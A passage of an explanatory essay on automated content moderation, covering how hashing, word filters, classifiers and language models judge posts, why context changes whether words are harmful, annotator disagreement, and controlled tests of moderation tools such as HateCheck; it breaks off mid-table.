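# Automated content moderation, context, and trust in online communities

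## How automated moderation works and what context means

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts and accounts may stay on an online service, and what should happen to the rest. In the early years of online forums, people did this by hand, often the forum's founders. Communities began using software as the number of posts grew. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) reports that by 1993, users of Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, were trying out automatic spam filters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in three months.

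Automated moderation uses software to detect posts or accounts that may break the rules, then remove them, limit how many people see them, or flag them for a person to check. Companies such as Meta use it, as do volunteer-run communities such as the forums on Reddit. The term covers several techniques that fail in different ways, so it helps to follow a single post through all of them.

### One post, from publication to appeal

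Suppose a woman receives an abusive message containing a slur and posts a screenshot of it to a large social network with the caption "Third one this week." She is showing people what someone sent her, which breaks no rule. Gorwa and colleagues note that platforms are reluctant to disclose how their moderation systems fit together, so the process described below is a composite, and smaller services use only parts of it.

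The check that needs the least computing power compares the image with files that moderators have already banned. Software runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and looks that string up in a database. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so anyone could evade this check by cropping the picture. Moderation systems mostly use perceptual hashes instead, which pick up features such as shapes and corners and give similar pictures similar strings. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those at upload, but some 300,000 got through.

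Matching works well for material that no context could excuse. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives child sexual abuse images as the clear example. Matching works poorly for war footage, because a human rights group documenting a crime and a terrorist group making propaganda may post the same clip. The woman's screenshot matches nothing in the database, so it continues through the moderation system.

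Word lists are the next method. Character-recognition software first extracts the abusive words from the image. A filter then compares them with a blocklist, which may hold exact words or patterns that match many spellings. The slur is on the list, so the filter catches her post just as it would have caught the original message. Crude lists also catch innocent words that contain a rude one, such as "association". An error in such a rule takes effect everywhere at once. In March 2021, a bug at Twitter suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". TSPA uses this case in its chapter on the risks of automation.

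Suppose this platform treats a word-list hit as a reason to look further and sends the post to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score new posts for a category such as hate speech. People label the examples "abusive" or "not abusive", and the classifier approximates their choices with a number between 0 and 1. Text about hate speech shares a lot of its vocabulary with hate speech, so a classifier is more likely to misjudge posts by people who are often the targets of abuse. In this example, the woman's post scores 0.93.

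The newest stage is LLM moderation, in which the platform gives a large language model its written rules together with a post and asks whether the post breaks them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) notes that a moderator can then change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. The paper also explains that the model's developer has written instructions that take priority over the moderator's, so the model may not apply a rule as firmly as it is worded. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a large model is often too slow and expensive to run on every post, so platforms typically keep it for ambiguous posts that smaller models handle poorly. The woman's post is one of those. A language model that receives the caption along with the screenshot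 has a fair chance of recognising a quotation, but if it receives only the extracted text, it has only the abuse to judge.

A moderation system still has to turn these scores and labels into decisions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The system usually acts when a score passes a set threshold. TSPA's illustration has two thresholds, with automatic removal above 0.99 and human review between 0.8 and 0.99. At 0.93, the screenshot goes to a human reviewer, who might be in a hurry, see a slur and take the post down.

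In the European Union, the platform must then give her a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for the restriction under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* covers demotion as well as removal. According to the online guide *Article 17*, the statement must include, among other things, the facts the provider relied on and whether it used automated decision-making. Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Companies also have their own reasons to keep people involved in appeals, since they learn from appeals what the software got wrong. Meta, which began a phased move to more advanced AI review in 2026, says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make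 the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account.

### Platforms, volunteers and who controls the tools

On Facebook, one company writes the rules, builds the software and hears the appeals, while Reddit divides this work. Under Reddit's content policy, company staff, called admins, enforce a short set of site-wide rules, and volunteer moderators enforce the rules of each community, or subreddit, so a post can satisfy one set of rules and break the other.

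AutoModerator, the best-known tool for volunteer moderators, acts on posts that match patterns set by a community's moderators. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator. In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which a language model assesses whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reported that Rules Hub and two companion tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Reddit had tried Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by then, and said it was not ready to replace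 existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

| Tool | Who decides what it catches | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hash databases and classifiers on a large platform | The company | The company |
| Reddit's AutoModerator | The community's moderators, pattern by pattern | The moderators |
| Reddit's Rules Hub | The moderators write the rule; a language model interprets it | The moderators choose review, filtering or removal |
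| Discord's AutoMod | The moderators, with their own word lists or Discord's | The moderators |
| Substack's reply rules | The newsletter's owner writes them; software interprets them | Software hides the reply; the owner can switch this off |

The systems in the table that use a language model split control between the moderators and the company that runs the model. A moderator who writes a pattern for AutoModerator can read it back and see why it caught a post. With Rules Hub, moderators can test a rule on old posts and inspect the logs, but the company could change the results by updating the model, even if the rule's wording stays the same. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules to suit what the model handles well.

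Human review has gaps too. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed 110 moderators about Reddit's review queue, the list of posts waiting for a moderator, and found that many could not make decisions from the queue alone.

### The kinds of context

Context here means whatever lies outside the post itself and bears on its meaning. It comes in several kinds:

- Thread: "Do it" is encouragement under a question about adopting a dog, and something else entirely under a message about suicide.
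- Speaker: members of an insulted group may use the insult among themselves without contempt, which makes it a reclaimed slur.
- Audience: a crude joke about a dead man may be affectionate among his friends and cruel on his memorial page.
- Community norms: in a forum where people ask strangers to mock their photographs, an insult is what they came for.
- Place: Bitche is a town in France, and a filter built mostly on English text may treat its name as profanity.
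- Time: "See you at the parade" reads differently in the week after an attack on one.
- Intent: the woman with the screenshot repeats a slur in order to condemn it, which is a form of counterspeech.

A moderator may need more than one of these to judge a post. To read "Third one this week" correctly, they have to understand that the woman received the message and why she is showing it.

### Counting mistakes

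Any moderation system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted post that the system treats as a violation; if the post is removed, the error is also a wrongful removal. A false negative is a violating post that the system misses. Precision and recall summarise these errors. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught.

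In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 break the rules. A classifier with a loose threshold catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts. With a strict threshold, the same classifier catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. The system removes every post it flags.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
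| Permitted posts removed | 9,900 | 990 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | about 48% | about 88% |

At the loose threshold, more than half of the removals are wrong even though the error rate is only 1%, because permitted posts outnumber violations 990,000 to 10,000. The strict threshold avoids most of these wrong removals but lets through three times as many violations. These figures alone don't determine which threshold is better, and the answer presumably differs between spam and death threats.

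A platform can also use the two thresholds together, as in TSPA's illustration, removing posts above the strict one and sending those between the two to human reviewers. Reviewers would then receive 10,910 posts, of which 2,000, or about one in five, break the rules.

A classifier's precision falls when violations are rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. Meta's prevalence figures count what people view, so they are only a rough guide to what people post. If 0.15% of the million posts broke the rules, the strict threshold would remove 1,050 violating posts and about 1,000 permitted ones, and its precision would fall from 88% to 51% with no change in the classifier.

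A company's reported error rate also depends on what it divides by. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These figures describe the same mistakes, which were about one in ten removals but less than 0.1% of all content. Neither figure is enough to calculate recall. Overall precision can also hide low precision in one category. If a platform removes 9,000 posts as spam, 99% of them correctly, and 1,000 as hate speech, only half of them correctly, its overall precision is still 94%.

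### Opacity and trust

Opacity is members' inability to learn what a moderation decision was, which rule it applied, who or what made it, and how to contest it. Any of these can be missing without the others. A platform that quietly shows a post to fewer people hides the decision itself, while one that writes "you violated our community guidelines" hides which rule it applied. Opacity does not depend on whether the decision was correct.

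Some of the opacity in automated moderation is deliberate. According to TSPA, platforms usually withhold the exact signals their models use because violators would exploit them, and Neumann and colleagues report the same worry among people who write prompts for language models. Some is technical, because engineers often cannot extract a readable reason from a large neural network. Gorwa and colleagues argued in 2020 that automation would make moderation even harder for outsiders to audit.

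Trust is a willingness to rely on decisions without checking each one. In moderation, a member may trust the moderator, the tool or the platform without trusting the other two. Someone might respect the volunteers who run a gardening forum, think their word filter is stupid, and believe that the company hosting them cares only about advertisers. A removal through Rules Hub involves all three, so a member who sees only that the post is gone may blame the wrong one. Survey answers about "trust in moderation" are therefore hard to interpret when the questions don't specify a moderator, tool or platform.

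### Two claims and the evidence for them

Critics of automated moderation claim, among other things, that the software misjudges posts whose harm depends on context. Testing this means checking whether it makes mistakes more often on quoted abuse, reclaimed slurs, jokes and similar posts than on others, and it helps to know how human moderators do on the same material. Studies of human judges measure how much context changes their verdicts on the same words. Controlled tests run selected posts through a tool and count the errors, but the results depend on who selected the posts. Logs and company reports cover many real decisions, usually in categories the company chose. Research on how emotional content spreads helps show what moderators have to deal with and how fast. Individual cases can show exactly how a decision went wrong, but not how often such mistakes happen.

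The other claim is that members trust moderators and platforms less when they cannot understand moderation decisions. People tend to be annoyed when their posts are removed, even if they are told why, so it is hard to separate the effect of an unclear decision from the effect of the removal itself. Interviews and surveys record what members and moderators say about such decisions. Experiments are the most direct test because they can hold the removal fixed and vary only the explanation, but their participants spend only a few minutes in an invented forum, so the results may not apply to communities where people have been members for years.

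## Why the same words can be harmful or harmless

The sentence "Go back where you came from" is abuse when a stranger writes it under a photograph of a woman in a headscarf. If the woman posts it in a thread where people list things strangers have shouted at them, she is reporting abuse. On a video game forum, in reply to a player who has taken a wrong turn in a cave, it gives directions. A filter that receives only those six words gets the same input in all three cases, so it cannot classify them all correctly.

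The text of a post limits what it can mean, and often that is enough to judge it. Most spam, for example, is spam in any thread. But the text of some posts leaves two or more readings open, one of which breaks the rules. This ambiguity is the core of the argument that software misjudges posts whose harm depends on context.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, makes a stronger claim. It defines toxicity as a breach of an audience's norms that causes stress, so there is no toxicity to detect until a message reaches particular people in a particular setting. Most detection systems instead treat toxicity as something in the text and use context, if at all, as an extra clue. Under the paper's definition, the same post can be toxic for one audience and not for another. This is a problem for a large platform, where both audiences might read the post within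 the same hour and the company has to either keep it or remove it. The case against automated moderation needs only the weaker claim that some verdicts depend on facts outside the text, which software often lacks or misreads.

### Posts that mislead when read alone

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to hate speech and misinformation in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. One of their examples pairs the statement that Jews are born greedy with a reply explaining that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. The reply has to repeat the charge to rebut it. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of words shared by the reply and the original averaged 3.44 words, enough for a word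 filter to catch. Quotation marks would help show which words a writer is only mentioning, but people writing informally online often leave them out.

People sometimes repeat hateful words to condemn them, as in counterspeech, or to report what happened to them, as in testimony. Testimony often needs the exact word. For example, a tenant whose landlord called her a slur leaves out the important part if she writes only that the landlord "was rude".

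Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because the speaker is using the word, not just mentioning it. Nothing in the sentence marks it as harmless, so whether it is harmful depends on who is speaking and to whom. Researchers sometimes leave such posts out of their studies. For example, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) excluded posts in African American English that seemed to have an anti-Black meaning, because self-deprecation, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs made their harm too complicated to judge in that study.

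Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning of a sentence. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, quote a tweet that reads "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" It was a reply to news about a university trustee's limited sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of child sexual abuse. The writer was mocking the trustee. Someone who sees only the tweet could easily take it for an attack on the victims.

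Coded language uses innocent-looking words to convey a hateful meaning. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 to stand for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but a username ending in 88 may also belong to someone born in 1988. A filter that treats every 88 the same way will either miss neo-Nazis or block people who were born that year.

### Rules that depend on intent

Many platforms' rules refer to what the speaker meant, because words alone can mislead. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) collected examples of such rules from May 2024 in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*. Twitter's definition of hateful groups covered those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram said it might allow hate speech shared to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked users to make that intent clear. TikTok's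 definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people because of who they are, so a post could break the rule by its effect alone.

Wang and colleagues argue from these rules that moderation software needs other kinds of information besides the speaker's words. Under most policies, whether a post is abusive depends on somebody's state of mind, usually the speaker's, and software cannot reliably determine that from the words. People face the same difficulty offline and rely on outward evidence, such as a signature showing that someone meant to enter a contract. A short post from an unfamiliar account contains very little evidence of that sort.

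The data that researchers use to train classifiers rarely supplies the missing information about intent and context. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive posts. In 20 of them, the instructions for annotators, who label the examples, mentioned intent. In 15, annotators received some context, such as the surrounding conversation. Only three papers mentioned intent in the instructions, provided context, and asked annotators to identify the target. With most of these datasets, a classifier therefore learns from annotators' guesses about what the speaker meant. The same review covered 168 papers on detection methods from 2013 to early 2024, and only two of those methods took the platform's rules into account. LLM moderation has since changed this, because the rules go into the prompt.

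Wang and colleagues propose, among other remedies, asking people their purpose when they post or share certain kinds of material. This would give moderators evidence they now lack, and it might make some people reconsider. But it would work best with honest people, because a harasser could also choose "raising awareness" from a menu.

A platform could ignore intent and judge posts by their effects, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge some frameworks do. The system would then need to know who is likely to read a post and how they will take it, and the text doesn't contain that either.

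### Three obstacles, and what a stronger model would change

Critics often say that software "doesn't understand context", which runs together three different problems.

A moderation system may never receive the context it needs to judge a post. If it gets "Go back where you came from" without the thread, a stronger model could make a better guess from what such words usually mean, or flag the post as ambiguous and pass it to a person, but it would still be guessing. The system needs the missing facts. The platform already holds some of them, such as the earlier messages and the history between two accounts, and Wang and colleagues suggest software that looks up relevant records and adds them to the model's input. However, giving more people or programs access to someone's history reduces their privacy. Other facts were never on the platform. For example, two men who insult each other in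 public may have been friends since school, though nothing they have posted shows it.

People may also disagree about the standard. Suppose everyone knows the woman was quoting a stranger, but some members of the group still want the slur removed because they do not wish to read it. A stronger model may help by predicting quite accurately who will object and why, but a moderator, a community or a company still has to choose the standard.

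Finally, a system may have enough information but draw the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, labeled a message as a threat when its writer jokingly promised to kill someone for leaving the dishes undone again. Most people could tell from the mention of dishes that this was a joke. The counterspeech that Gligorić and colleagues collected also usually makes the writer's position clear, as when a reply calls a claim a medieval stereotype. Yet in their 2024 tests, GPT-4 mistook a fifth of the hateful phrases mentioned in counterspeech for the writer's own statements. A stronger model should avoid many of these errors.

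A single post can raise all three problems. If a system receives only the words extracted from the screenshot captioned "Third one this week", it lacks information. If it also receives the caption but still classifies the post as abuse, it has drawn a weak inference. Whether the platform should blur the slur when everybody recognises the screenshot as testimony is a question about standards. If a platform counts all of these as the same kind of error, it can't tell from the total whether to buy a better model, give the system the surrounding thread or rewrite the rule.

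### How often the conversation changes the verdict

To see how much missing information matters, researchers ask people to label the same posts with and without the surrounding conversation, then compare the labels. These results have not become outdated as scores for models from the same years have, because the judges are people.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of paid online workers judge 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only in context and four only when shown alone. "Great argument!", for example, looks like praise until the reader sees that it answers someone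 who has just called another editor stupid. The researchers then had workers judge another 20,000 comments, half alone and half in context, and again found a higher share of toxic comments in context.

Menini and colleagues had workers judge 8,018 reply tweets, first with the whole preceding thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. The tweets seemed less harmful when workers saw the thread.

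| Study | Posts | Harmful when judged alone | Harmful when judged in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, same comments | 250 Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, different comments | 10,000 Wikipedia comments in each condition | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 18% | 10% |

The difference in direction probably comes from the material. On Twitter people swear at their friends, so a tweet may look abusive until the reader sees the friendly exchange around it. Menini and colleagues measured how strongly the "abusive" label was associated with the presence of a swear word, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The figure was 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they also saw the thread, so without context they relied heavily on swear words. Wikipedia's editors presumably swear less,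 and there context is more likely to reveal a politely worded insult.

Menini and colleagues also report that workers labeled a smaller share of tweets abusive when the thread was longer. The share was 12% for tweets with one earlier message, 10% for those with two to five, and 6% for those with more. Some of that pattern also appeared when workers judged the same tweets without the thread, labeling 20%, 18% and 14% abusive. Seeing the thread lowered the share by about eight percentage points in each group.

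In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) tested how context affects people's judgments of 10,000 comments from a public dataset. Ten people had already judged each comment alone, and the researchers had five others judge it alongside the comment before it. The yes-or-no verdict stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. The share of judges who called a comment toxic changed more often, falling for 24.3% of comments and rising for 9.6%, though some of these changes must be noise because the second group was smaller and made up of different people. One comment asked whether someone was revealing "innate bigotry and racism". Of the people who saw it alone, 70% found it toxic, but nobody who also saw the previous comment did. The previous comment complained about foreigners who had ruined their own country's environment and were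 coming to do the same here.

Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the 2020 study. In both studies, only about one in twenty verdicts changed, but the numbers moved in opposite directions.

The one-in-twenty figure is low largely because most comments are harmless with or without their thread. Moderators care more about the posts that somebody might remove. Workers who saw the context labelled 16 of the 250 Wikipedia comments toxic, and the other group had not labelled nine of those 16 toxic. Of the 1,472 tweets that workers called abusive when they saw them alone, at least 672 (46%) lost the label once workers saw the thread. The Wikipedia counts are very small, and some labels would have changed anyway because judges are inconsistent, but the thread seems to matter often for posts that look bad enough to remove.

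In these studies, "context" mostly means the preceding messages, which leaves out the speaker's identity, the community's norms and what happened offline. The studies may therefore underestimate the effect of context as a whole. More context also doesn't help if people don't read it. In their early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore all of them, so they showed only one and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

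### What happens when judges disagree

People may apply different standards even when they can see the whole thread. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compares the annotators who label training data to a jury in which the majority rules. The label a comment receives can then depend on who the annotators are.

In one of two studies by Sap and colleagues, 641 people in the United States each rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist attitudes, which includes items denying that racial inequality exists, found the anti-Black posts less offensive. This was the strongest pattern for those posts, with a correlation of −0.51 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Political conservatism had a weaker correlation in the same direction, at −0.37. The raters' own race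 made a fairly small difference. On a five-point scale, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85, and white participants gave them 3.59.

In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six people to a post, which is closer to how researchers build training data. Again, people who scored higher on racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. Across the two studies, more conservative raters also tended to rate posts written in African American English as more toxic. A classifier can inherit such preferences. When Sap and colleagues checked Perspective, a toxicity detector developed at Google, its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs better than they matched other people's ratings.

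A reader's experience also affects whether a comment seems toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, a largely anonymous message board. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. They may be more sensitive than others or better at recognising abuse, but a survey of opinions can't show which.

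These participants gave their own opinions rather than applying a written rule, so trained moderators with a clear policy might agree more. But training may not solve the problem. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and a study of one popular subreddit whose moderators disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

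Gordon and colleagues studied how disagreement among the people labeling comments affects a classifier's score. Researchers normally take the majority label for each comment as the truth and count how often the classifier matches it, which ignores everyone who was outvoted. But some dissenting labels are only slips, and it would be unfair to hold a classifier to those. Their method tries to separate firm opinions from slips by looking at people who judged the same comment twice. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

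Gordon and colleagues give the example of a comment that six out of ten annotators call toxic. On comments with a similar split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of 17.6%. After allowing for these slips, the researchers estimate that 54% of the labels are firm "toxic" opinions, 28% are firm "not toxic" opinions and 18% are slips. An ordinary test would count a classifier that calls the comment toxic as correct because it agrees with the majority, even though about a third of the firm opinions disagree with it.

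The researchers applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million comments and measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One strong classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against people's firm individual opinions. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would score 1 against the majority labels and 0.734 against the individual opinions, so predicting the majority better would have raised the real classifier's score against those opinions by less than 0.01.

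The hypothetical classifier's recall fell to 0.494, meaning that about half of all the firm "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority had judged acceptable. The people who hold these opinions were outvoted, and their opinions are not mistakes that a better training set would correct.

The exact numbers depend on the method used to estimate the slips, and another method put the imaginary classifier at 0.806. The ceiling also doesn't apply to every community, because a general pool of annotators labelled the 1.8 million comments. Members of a small forum who share a sense of humour may agree much more. This supports letting communities set their own standards, and it raises the question of who should apply them.

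### Giving a community's rules to a language model

LLM moderation seems to suit such communities well, since members can write the standard in their own words and the model applies it. In 2025, OpenAI released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation. Neumann and colleagues argue that this approach leaves out much of moderation. Moderators discuss borderline cases, members appeal, and the rules change as a result. In their view, a model that applies the rules for moderators interrupts this process, and the volunteers gradually lose the expertise they gained from moderating.

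Suppose a forum for bereaved people has a rule against mocking the dead, and a widower posts a bleak joke about his wife's terrible cooking. Two moderators disagree about it, so they consult the others, and the group improves the rule by allowing people to joke about their own dead. A language model might also have allowed the joke, but nobody would have noticed that the rule needed changing.

Neumann and colleagues argue this without presenting data. They say that prompts don't control a model's behaviour reliably enough, which was a fair complaint in 2026 but will probably matter less as models improve. They also say that a model works from past language, while the meaning of words keeps changing. This is partly a lack of information, which moderators can reduce by adding recent decisions to the prompt. But someone has to notice the new meaning first, usually a person who spends time in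 the community.

The argument about accountability applies however good the model is. A member who loses a post can ask a moderator to justify the decision, and in communities that allow it, the other members can replace a moderator who keeps deciding badly. Neumann and colleagues argue that a model can't bear responsibility in this way and should therefore only assist people. A community that lets a model remove posts but has people decide every appeal meets much of this objection, as long as those people reconsider the case and don't just confirm the model's decision.

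AutoModerator has removed posts without any discussion for years, yet Reddit's volunteers still argue about their rules. A language model that clears the obvious cases could leave them more time for the rest. But AutoModerator catches what moderators set it to catch, whereas a language model can also decide the unclear cases, from which moderators learn. The danger that Neumann and colleagues describe therefore seems greatest where a community lets the model remove borderline posts, and much smaller where the model sends them to the volunteers.

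One could test this by comparing communities that chose different settings. The comparison would show whether, after a year, communities that let the model remove borderline posts revise their rules less often, and whether their moderators still judge new cases as the members would. If these communities do not differ from the others, the claim about lost expertise is probably wrong, though the one about accountability would stand.

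### Human reviewers, and judging the system as a whole

The comparisons so far have been between software and careful people who can read the thread, but real reviewers often can't. They may see a post on its own, with a long queue behind it and a few seconds to decide. Menini's workers called 18% of tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw them in context. People also contradict themselves, as the repeated labels in Gordon's data show. A platform that replaces software with hurried reviewers who see no more than the software did should not expect many fewer errors caused by missing information.

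This reply answers only part of the case against automation. Two hurried reviewers will make different mistakes, so a second reviewer may restore a post that the first wrongly removed. A model that misclassifies a phrase will make the same mistake for everyone who uses the phrase, and will repeat it on appeal if the platform uses the same model there.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that arguing about individual posts is largely a distraction. Her *Governing Online Speech* (2021) starts from Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Within weeks, automated enforcement was hindering volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while other sellers' mask advertisements, including scams, kept running. Any rule on a platform of that size will produce both kinds of error, so Douek argues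 that the useful questions are how much error is reasonable and which kind to prefer. A platform may sensibly accept more wrongful removals during a riot than in an ordinary week.

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) uses this to criticize regulation. Lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a court that hears one case at a time, so they give users more rights to explanations and appeals. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to look at earlier decisions, such as how a platform designs its systems. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show*, Douek said there was no evidence that more process for each user would make decisions more accurate, and questioned the point of an appeal six months after a Facebook post, though the final Digital Services Act kept the six-month period for appeals.

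Douek's most telling example in that interview comes from a quarterly report of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions. People appealing to restore their own content outnumbered those appealing to remove someone else's by twenty to one. People care more about their own posts, and it is hard to believe that Facebook was twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A platform that learned about its errors only from appeals would find out about many wrongful removals but very little of the abuse it missed.

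Klonick (2023), also a law professor, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for two decades and that nobody holds the view Douek attacks. She adds that individual decisions are parts of the system, so understanding the whole requires studying them too. She worries that setting the two approaches against each other will endanger the protections users have already won.

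Appeals are a poor way to estimate error rates, for the reason Douek gives. But an overall error rate can be low even when the mistakes fall mostly on people who quote abuse to report it, because their posts are a small part of the total. Checking for this requires sampling both posts the platform kept and posts it removed, sorting them by kind, and having people who can see the thread decide whether each post broke the rules.

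## What controlled tests of moderation tools show

Outsiders can rarely check a platform's moderation directly because they cannot see the posts it has removed. But they can write or collect posts, decide how each should be moderated, and run them through a moderation tool. This lets them include hundreds of posts of the kind that critics say software gets wrong, even if such posts are rare on real platforms.

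### Sentences that differ by a word

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled posts kept out of its training data. This gives them a single score, which can hide systematic errors. If nearly every post in the collection that contains a certain slur is abusive, a classifier that always flags the slur will score well, and nobody will notice that it also flags posts that only quote the slur.

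A functional test checks for one such habit at a time. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 of these tests for hate speech in English. The researchers chose them by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 British, German and American organisations. Several interviewees complained that software penalises users who quote abuse to call it out. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones.

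The simplest pair, "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", differs by one word, and a sound classifier should flag only the first. Other harmless sentences negate a hateful statement ("No Muslim deserves to die") or quote one and call it hurtful. The researchers produced most sentences from templates by inserting each of seven groups, such as women, disabled people and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from its template. That left 3,728 sentences, averaging about nine words.

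In December 2020 and January 2021, the researchers ran these sentences through Google's Perspective and a commercial filter, SiftNinja. They also tested two classifiers they had trained themselves.

| Kind of sentence | Right verdict | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Swearing without hatred | Harmless | 98.0% | 100% |
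| Praise for a group | Harmless | 54.0% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate speech quoted to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective caught nearly all the blunt hatred and rarely flagged harmless swearing. But it also flagged almost half of the sentences like "I love immigrants" and 128 of the 133 sentences that negated a hateful statement. SiftNinja did much better on harmless sentences, but only because it let almost everything through, including 91% of the hateful sentences. A test of only harmless sentences would have ranked it far ahead of Perspective.

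Whether Perspective flagged a reclaimed slur depended heavily on the word. It flagged all 51 sentences that contained a variant of the n-word or one of two homophobic slurs, but only 7 of the 30 that contained "queer" or the b-word. Training data also mattered a great deal. The researchers' own two classifiers had the same architecture but were trained on different collections of tweets, and one classified praise for a group correctly 53% of the time, compared with 22% for the other.

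HateCheck is better at revealing a tool's defects than at showing that the tool works. A filter that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has a clear defect, but one that passes every test might still fail on a long post full of slang, because the tests cover only 29 known mistakes in short, tidy sentences. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed about which jokes are hateful.

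### Five commercial services in 2024

Many websites buy moderation from a large technology company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services between March and August 2024: Perspective and those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers sent about five million queries, drawing on four collections of text in which half the examples were hateful.

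The results differed greatly between collections. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, Civil Comments contains longer comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short, often crude posts. Each cell of this table gives the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Collection | Perspective | Amazon | Google |
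|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 1% / 75% | 7% / 52% | 39% / 36% |
| Civil Comments | 3% / 21% | 8% / 8% | 58% / 2% |
| HateXplain | 42% / 21% | 44% / 20% | 77% / 4% |

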